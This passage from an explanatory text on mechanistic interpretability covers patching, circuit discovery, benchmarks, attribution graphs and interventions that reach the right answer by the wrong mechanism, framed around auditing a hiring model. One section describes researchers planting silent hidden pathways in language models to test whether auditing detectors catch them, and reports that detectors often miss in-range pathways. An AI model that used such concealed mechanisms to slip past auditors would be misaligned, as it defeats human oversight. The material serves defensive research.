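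Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did look for that peak, in models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Every token in such a model can draw on every other, so corrupting the subject may change even the states before it. Park and Jo compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary models of similar size. In all four, the effect peaked in the feed-forward blocks of the early to middle layers at the last subject token. The peaks in LLaDA and Dream were lower and more spread out, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, and Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying the edits, in line with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

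Patching may become more useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a version for models that pass on intermediate results as hidden states instead of words. The investigator corrupts one input position at a time, then restores individual hidden states, including those at the positions where the model reasons without words. For a model with three layers and a ten-token input, this takes 76 patched runs per corrupted example. Such a model leaves no written reasoning for an auditor to edit, but she can still alter an intermediate state and see whether the answer changes.

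## How are single effects combined into an account of the whole computation?

In the invented hiring example, restoring one hidden state at layer 20 recovered 81% of the gap between the Yes run and the No run. The auditor knows that much of the name's effect passes through this state, but not what the state represents. It could encode the candidate's probable race, her probable sex, or how rare her name is. The auditor also doesn't know which later components use the state, or how.

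In their survey of causal methods, Mueller and colleagues object to explanations in terms of whole layers because a layer holds many kinds of information at once. Finding that a layer matters therefore doesn't show how the model encodes or uses the relevant part. Smaller units help only a little, since one neuron, a single number within a layer, may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and most attention heads have several functions.

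A fuller account needs the connections between components, and the meaning of what passes along them.

### From components to connections

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state, and every later component receives the running total. If an investigator patches attention head A, she therefore changes the input of everything after it. Path patching changes what A sends to one chosen component, B, and leaves A's other connections alone. The investigator saves the outputs from a clean and a corrupted run, then recomputes B with this input:

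$$\text{input to } B = \sum_{u} z_u \;-\; z_A \;+\; z'_A$$

Here $z_u$ is the clean output of each earlier component $u$, and $z'_A$ is A's output in the corrupted run. B's new output then passes to the later layers as usual. If corrupting A everywhere lowers the logit difference by 1.0, and corrupting only the connection from A to B lowers it by 0.7, then most of A's effect on the decision probably runs through B. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that other kinds of patching do not show how components affect each other in this way.

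Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary, in which John's name appears twice and "Mary" is the right answer. They started from the heads that copy a name into the answer and asked which earlier heads influence what those heads attend to. This led them to heads that steer attention away from "John", and from there to heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. Together, these heads find the repeated name, exclude it and copy the other one. The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 heads. Researchers call such a set of components and connections a circuit.

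### The cost of searching every connection

Wang and colleagues searched largely by hand. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery). It works backwards from the output, dropping each connection, or edge, whose corruption makes little difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge.

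GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, by the count that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give. For exact effects, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at

$$2 \times N_{\text{edges}} \times N_{\text{samples}}$$

forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. With 1,000 pairs of prompts this comes to about 65 million passes. Saving the clean runs instead of repeating them for every edge would halve the number, which is still a great deal for a model from 2019 with 12 layers.

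Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Neel Nanda proposed it, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. It replaces each patched run with a first-order approximation:

$$\text{effect of corrupting } e \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

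Here $e$ is the activation passed along an edge, and $L$ is the measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The gradient $\partial L/\partial e_{\text{clean}}$ is the slope of $L$ with respect to $e$ in the clean run. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this slope for every edge. Each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so 1,000 pairs take 3,000 passes instead of 65 million.

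### Where the shortcut fails

A slope at one point is a poor guide to a large change if the curve bends. Suppose the output depends on a single activation $z$ as $\tanh(z)$, which rises steeply and then levels off:

| Activation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, corruption lowers the output by 0.96. The shortcut multiplies the slope at 2 by the change in activation and predicts a fall of only 0.14, because the output has saturated. An investigator would probably discard this edge even though the output depends on it. If the clean activation is 0 and the corrupted one is 2, the shortcut predicts a rise of 2, about twice the true change.

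Syed and colleagues found errors of the second kind when they compared the shortcut with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the shortcut's tended to be about twice as large. On two of three tasks, the shortcut's circuits were still closer than ACDC's to those people had found by hand. This may be because a search only has to separate the important edges from thousands of irrelevant ones, and even quite inaccurate scores can be enough for that.

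Hanna and colleagues reduced the saturation problem with integrated gradients, which average the slope over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. They found five steps were enough. In the table, averaging the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 gives 0.39 and a predicted fall of 0.78, much closer to the actual fall of 0.96. Their method blends the two prompts' embeddings and recomputes the network at each step. A slower variant blends the activations inside the network instead.

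### Scoring a circuit

A search always returns some circuit, so researchers need a way to tell whether it is any good. The usual test is to keep the edges in the circuit clean, corrupt all the others and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component corrupted. If the full model has a logit difference of +3, the fully corrupted model −1 and the circuit +2.4, the faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 85%. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least that much with 1% to 2% of the edges, which in GPT-2 small means up to about 650.

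A circuit should be complete as well as faithful, which means that it leaves out nothing important, including components that work against the answer. In the John and Mary task, a circuit that omitted the two heads that lower the correct name's score could outperform the full model while misdescribing it. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same parts from both the circuit and the model and checking whether the two changed alike, but it isn't clear which parts to remove. A circuit should also be minimal, which means that it contains nothing it could do without. Without this requirement, the entire model would count as its own best explanation, because it is perfectly faithful and complete.

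Early studies scored automated searches by how much their circuits overlapped with circuits that people had found. Hanna and colleagues showed that overlap can mislead. In a task where GPT-2 small has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, the first-order shortcut produced circuits that recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. They lacked the connection from the input to the first feed-forward block, without which most of the rest was useless. Integrated gradients gave that connection a high score. But in the John and Mary task, circuits from both shortcuts levelled off at about 60% faithfulness, while those from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

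The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares searches across four tasks and a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its scores measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges. Zero is best. Mueller and his many co-authors would rarely know the true circuit, so they also trained a small model to use a circuit they had designed, and measured how well each method ranked the real edges above the others. On that test 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

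| Method | Ranking of edges in the designed circuit | CMD, John and Mary task, GPT-2 small | CMD, hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

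Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average across all the models and tasks. All the shortcuts did worse on the science questions, which are the closest of these tasks to ordinary use. Exact patching did poorly on the designed circuit, which is odd because the other methods only approximate exact patching. The MIB team suggest that they gave it too few examples because it was so slow, and that testing edges one at a time cannot predict the effect of changing many together.

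The small distances are less impressive than they look because CMD gives little weight to the smallest circuits, which are the only ones a person could hope to read. It weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges contribute only 5% of the score. A method could recover nothing until its circuits held 2% or 3% of the edges and still score about 0.03.

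Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe other teams' attempts to beat these results. One team dropped edges whose effect changed sign from one sample of the data to another, and got some of the lowest distances. Another averaged the scores of four search methods and raised a second measure, the average of $f$ itself, from 1.85 to 2.43 on the John and Mary task. A value above 1 means the circuits prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. A higher value is useful to someone looking for the components that favour an answer, but it does not make the circuits a better description of the model. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the ranking depended on the measure.

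### Testing what a hidden direction stands for

Even when a circuit has perfect scores, an investigator still has to find out what its states represent. They can guess what one state represents and test the guess with an interchange intervention. For example, a model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Perhaps it works out whether the subject is singular or plural, stores the result and uses it later to choose the verb.

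The investigator writes this guess as a small program with a variable called *number*. She runs the program on "The keys on the cabinet" but sets *number* to the value it has for "The teacher near the doors", so the program outputs "is" instead of "are". She then makes the matching change in the model by copying a hidden state, or part of one, from its run on the second sentence into its run on the first. If the model also switches to "is", that supports the guess. She repeats this test on many pairs of sentences, and the share on which the model and the program agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

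Ordinary patching tests whether a state affects the output, while an interchange intervention tests a prediction about what the output will be. The second sentence includes the plural "doors" to detect a model that stores the grammatical number of the nearest noun instead of the subject's. A good test also includes swaps that should not change the output, such as one between two plural subjects.

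Copying the whole state would carry over everything else in it as well, such as the fact that the sentence is about a teacher. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for the part that holds only the variable. In the simplest case this is a single direction $u$ of length one, and the swap is

$$h' = h_b + \big(\langle h_s,u\rangle - \langle h_b,u\rangle\big)\,u$$

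Here $h_b$ is the state from the sentence being processed and $h_s$ is the state from the other sentence. The new state is $h_b$ with its position along $u$ replaced by that of $h_s$. Training adjusts $u$ until the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts, and the investigator then tests it on new pairs. Karvonen and Marks similarly edited states along a direction for race, but they moved every state to a fixed midpoint.

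DAS did better than the other methods tested in MIB, though how well it worked depended on the variable. In one task it had to change which continent a model associates with a city without disturbing the country or the language. In Llama-3.1 8B the outputs matched the prediction in 83% of tests at the best layer, compared with 62% when the whole state was swapped. For countries the figures were 64% and 53%. In half of these tests the answer should stay the same, so a swap that did nothing would score around 50%, which makes 64% a modest result.

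DAS did worse on addition. For 17 + 25, a program that carries the one outputs 42, but if we replace its carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, it outputs 32. DAS reached 65% at the best layer in Llama-3.1 8B and did no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. These models may not carry the one at all, or they may store the carry in a form that no linear direction captures.

Two methods from the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe allow for curved forms, and they raised the result for countries in Llama-3.1 8B from 64% to as much as 79%. However, Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method might find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use. An auditor could test this way whether a screening model has a variable for "meets the experience requirement", but she would have to think of the variable first.

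### A graph for one prompt

Attribution graphs are meant to find the variables and the connections between them at the same time, without starting from a guess. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Its best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or it might only have learned that "Austin" often follows "Dallas" and "capital".

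Researchers first build a replacement model by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward blocks. It represents each state with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The resulting features respond to far fewer things than a typical neuron does. A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

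The second step produces a graph for a single prompt. The transcoder never imitates the real blocks exactly, so the researchers add error nodes that supply the difference between the two outputs. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The graph records the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the same effects. The full graph is very large, so the researchers prune weak connections and group similar features by hand.

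In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features both feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to "Austin", so the model appears to use both the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

In the third step, researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento", so this is good evidence that the intermediate step is real and that the Texas features have the right label.

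Anthropic estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, a figure the research digest Knowledge Atlas repeats. The published cases are the successes. The replacement model also imitates the original loosely when it runs without error nodes. For the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

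The error nodes make the graph match the model's output on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them, so whatever passes through them stays unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain where the model attends, because the attention weights are held fixed. It can show that information moved from one token to another but not why an attention head moved it. In a hiring case, an auditor would want to know why the model attended to the candidate's name.

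Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* release lets outsiders try the method, and researchers have used its tools to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Groups from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. In 2026 Aryaman Arora and colleagues showed that the separate dictionary may not always be necessary. They traced circuits directly in a model's own feed-forward neurons, and on questions like the Dallas one they found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. This removes the need to train a transcoder and avoids the error that its imitation introduces.

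### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit can pass the usual tests and still reveal little about a particular behaviour. If removing it ruins the model's answers, that may be because it contains parts needed for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore tests two further properties. A circuit is consistent if it contains mostly the same parts across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

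They studied six tasks, including addition, logic, the John and Mary task and science questions, in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used integrated gradients to pick the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then set those parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They did all this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the parts, and once with individual feed-forward neurons:

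| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks. Removing the circuit for another task reduced a model's accuracy at addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but very few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. A second search method showed the same contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 for neurons, although its circuits overlapped little with those from the first method.

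The lack of specificity is less surprising given how much the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 feed-forward blocks. A model probably can't do much without some of these blocks. Setting them to zero is also crude, but Li and Subramani got the same pattern when they used average values instead. The parts unique to one task's circuit were mostly no more specific, with addition as the exception. Removing the parts unique to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

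The neuron circuits are too large for anyone to read. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so the top 10% is at least 22,900 neurons for each example. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary similar to a transcoder's, did not solve this problem in Gemma-2-2B. They were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

For an audit of one rejection, specificity may matter more than consistency. The applicant wants to know how the model handled her application, and an explanation can be correct even if the model used different neurons for another application. But before telling her that certain heads and blocks led the model from her name to the answer No, the auditor should remove them while the model does something unrelated, such as addition. If the model can no longer add, it needs those parts in general, and their importance is not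 evidence that they handle names in particular.

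## When does an intervention give the right answer for the wrong reason?

Patching experiments, and the circuits that researchers build from them, rest on the assumption that the model could reach the altered hidden state on some natural input. If it couldn't, the model may produce the expected answer by a route that it never uses on real applications, and an auditor would report a mechanism that played no part in the decision. An auditor can also miss a real cause, because patching a component may show little effect when other components compensate for the change.

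### How a patch creates a state the model never reaches

Researchers call a state off-distribution if an intervention creates it and natural inputs do not. Extreme edits can create such states, and some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Mixing two natural states can also create one, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the natural states for one answer fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that with enough pairs this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

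They also measured three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). In all three, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural variation would explain. The assumption that altered states resemble natural ones therefore often fails, though this does not make the methods invalid.

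Copying a whole state avoids mixing numbers within it, but the run still combines states from two inputs. In the invented hiring example, the layer-20 state at the name would come from one candidate and the states at the email address from another. Counterfactual queries avoid this problem because the model computes every hidden state from the edited application in the ordinary way, though the application itself may be odd.

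### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an off-distribution state can mislead. Suppose part of a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for one candidate's name and −1 for another's, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 for every application, although later layers would favour a Yes if it were 1. Neither number explains a decision, and swapping either one alone between two applications has no effect, since the first is unused and the second is 0 in both.

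Now suppose the auditor patches along the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, copying from the first candidate's state, (1, 0), into the second's, (−1, 0):

$$h' = (-1,0) + \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\big(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big)\,\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model moves towards Yes. The patch has used a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the model's output, to change the second number, which normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The auditor would conclude that the diagonal carries the name's effect, though no real application produces the state (0, 1).

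DAS might well find such a diagonal, because it searches for any direction that changes the output as intended. Feed-forward blocks can contain many of these diagonals. In GPT-2 small, the first matrix of each block expands the state to 3,072 numbers and the second reduces it to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in between have no effect on the second matrix's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked there, using the task in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary rather than John. The model needs to know which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this information inside a feed-forward block at layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute very little, and another in the full hidden state at that layer. They then split the direction in the block into a part that the second matrix uses and a part that it ignores:

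| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Runs that gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction inside the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part the second matrix uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part the second matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the full hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% would mean that the model no longer preferred either name. Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the preference for the right name. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence anything by itself eliminated most of this effect, which is strong evidence of a dormant pathway. In a similar test, the direction in the full hidden state kept most of its effect, so DAS can also find directions that the model actually uses.

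Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME-style edit can change the answer through a dormant pathway, so it can work even if the weights it changes don't store the fact. This may explain why tracing was a poor guide to editing in the experiments by Hase and colleagues.

### Is "illusion" the right word?

Several developers of DAS disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information. They accept that the directions will be common but do not consider them illusory.

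They also consider the evidence weak. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failed search, since their own study of another model, Alpaca, reached about 85%. They object to measuring the fall in logit difference because it can be large when the probabilities barely change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. That is true, but GPT-2 small rarely gives the two names such similar probabilities on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so a fall of nearly half is a substantial change in confidence. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

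Wu and colleagues also object to the test itself. Makelov and colleagues illustrated their argument with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into the three numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is just $x$. The third number seems to carry the signal. Yet patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the diagonal of the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output as patching the third number. Wu and colleagues then applied the test to the third number. When they kept only the part of its direction that affects the output, the patch produced 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that everyone considers genuine.

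The figure of 1.8 depends on a choice of scale. If we stretch the remaining part back to length one, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The supposedly illusory diagonal then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects its output. The test can't distinguish the two directions at either scale. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory is artificial in this network, since an equivalent description would make the diagonal the genuine direction. In a real transformer, such a description would have to mix numbers from different components, so there is more reason to treat one route as the model's own.

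Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about another experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted to a single pair may only bring back the other answer.

The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is an additional author on the version of the original paper that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024. For an applicant, the label matters less than whether the pathway was active when the model processed her application. A dormant pathway can't explain her rejection, though it may be an interesting fact about the network.

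### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural states harmless if it does not affect later computations, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs do not. They illustrate the pernicious kind with a small network that outputs class A if any of three units is active. Natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit but never the third, and examples of class B activate none of them.

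The investigator tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two classes to each B state. This changes the network's answer to A on both B examples. In one of them, the first unit becomes active, as it does in some natural A examples. In the other, only the third unit becomes active, so the network reaches the right answer in a way it never normally does. Someone who checked only the answers would judge the two interventions equally successful.

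A patch can also look harmless on the test prompts but have unwanted effects on others. Grant and colleagues extended their network with a third class, C, and a signal representing context. The same patch then produced A in some contexts and C in others, including some where the signal alone would not have produced C. An auditor can't test every context but can at least repeat a patch on applications for different jobs.

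Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. If an engineer claims only that a direction can be used to control the model's decisions, it may be acceptable for the intervention to work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. But this would undermine an auditor's claim that the model normally uses that direction to decide.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same value of the variable. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. But the penalty acts on both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the researchers had no general way to tell the two apart.

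*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures how far a patched state lies from natural ones, and labels a distant state harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if the effect is large. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but a patch can have a large effect for good reasons.

### Planting a pathway to test the detectors

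It is hard to check such rules in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which patches succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^{\top}x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a feed-forward block in a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is a threshold slightly above the highest value of $u^{\top}x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt, and the model's decisions don't change. If an intervention pushes the state past the threshold, the unit wakes up and moves the logit difference.

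Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including ordinary patches, average differences and DAS. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". They ran every intervention both with the planted pathways on and with them off. An intervention was a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on.

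Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One detector measures the patched state's distance from its nearest natural neighbours, and another measures its distance from a flat surface fitted to those neighbours by principal component analysis (PCA). On the gender task, these distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing in every model, and they never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance, which Nadaf's library uses, scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82.

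The suspicious states were often closer to natural ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while flipping it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. An auditor who checks only the patched state can therefore be wrongly reassured about the suspicious patches.

### Clamping what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's alternative is to look at what the patch does to later layers. They first record the range of each later feed-forward neuron over natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the patched run but clamp every neuron to its range, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. If the decision depended on unusual activity, much of it should disappear. They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC):

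$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\Delta)\,(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|\Delta_{\text{natural}}|}$$

Suppose a patched run has a logit difference of +3, clamping lowers it to +0.5, and a typical natural run has a difference of 2.5 in either direction. The HPC is then 2.5/2.5 = 1, so unusual activity contributed as much to the logit difference as a typical natural run has in total. An auditor can compute this without knowing where any hidden pathway lies.

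Clamping worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 across the models and tasks. This is partly by design, since that is what the test looks for. Liu and Chen therefore also built a harder kind of pathway, spread over 128 existing neurons that each stay within their normal range. Only the combination is unusual, much as an age of 24 and twenty years of experience are each common on applications but not together. For these pathways they tried a variant that first moves the whole pattern of activity towards similar natural patterns. The scores on the gender task were:

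| Model | Distance from natural states, visible pathway | Clamping, visible pathway | Clamping, in-range pathway | Clamping after moving towards natural patterns, in-range pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Here the visible pathway is spread over 64 neurons with no limit on their values, and the distance is based on PCA. The variant helped in both Pythia models, but no detector reliably caught in-range pathways in Qwen2.5-7B on this task. Clamping also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it could miss a hidden pathway through attention.

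An optimised search can also readily exploit the planted pathways as a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS in models with visible pathways, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the share was at most about 7%, probably because the natural signal there is strong. Penalising unusual downstream activity during training largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS in GPT-2 small. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, because DAS still succeeded on some examples, almost always through the planted pathways.

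### What happens in unmodified models

Because planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models with no pathways planted. They counted a success as suspect if its HPC was above 1. For ordinary patches, average differences and standard DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model or task.

The exception came from a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen excluded the direction that standard DAS had found, along with the one or four directions in which the states varied most, and searched for another direction that would still change the answer. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes were suspect with one direction of variation excluded and 47 of 155 with four, or about 30% in both cases. All the suspect successes came from patches at the last token. The neurons involved are active on natural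 inputs, but the patches pushed them beyond their usual range. In Pythia-6.9B, the same search with one direction of variation excluded had 2,232 successes, and none was suspect.

Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because Qwen has no planted pathway that could be switched off to confirm the diagnosis. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. Ordinary patches may be as safe as they look, or they may rely on combinations that the test can't detect. An auditor has more reason to suspect a direction she found by optimisation, particularly if she had already ruled out the obvious ones.

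### When a real cause shows no effect

The opposite error arises when later components compensate for a disabled one. Tom McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name when the primary name-copying heads are disabled.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Her throw therefore made no difference according to a simple counterfactual test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

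Two components can interact, just as two edits to an application can, so the effect of patching both may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, patching a primary head lowers the logit difference by 0.5, patching its backup has no effect, and patching both lowers it by 2.0. The interaction accounts for 1.5 of that 2.0, and testing one head at a time cannot reveal it.

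Compensation can even reverse the order of importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's primary name-copying heads, the effect was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. The backups evidently contribute in ordinary runs too, but ranking heads by these effects would still put the backups well above the primary heads.

The remedy is to stop the backups from reacting. In the puzzle, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, Suzy's throw makes a difference again. In the model, the investigator patches the primary heads and pins some later components to their values from the original run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pinned components witnesses, and they average over many choices of witnesses because nobody knows in advance which components to pin. This method raised the primary heads' effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

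However, pinning combines patched early components with later ones that behave as they would have without the patch, a combination that natural inputs may never produce. It could therefore prevent one error while introducing the other.

Redundancy may also explain a negative result from Nadaf's library. Nadaf compared how much each component added directly to a reward model's score with how much the score changed when he patched that component. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another, so direct contributions were a poor guide to the effect of patching. Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate for the patched component, which is plausible, but these correlations alone don't establish it.

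### Searching for groups instead of single components

Patching every possible group is impractical, since even 20 heads form more than a million groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' search program, JuntaLearner, learns which groups are worth trying. It gives each attention head an adjustable score, draws groups at random while favoring heads with high scores, and patches all the heads in a group together. It then raises the scores of heads in groups that have large effects. The groups start large, so that the search can detect heads that matter only in combination, and shrink as training proceeds.

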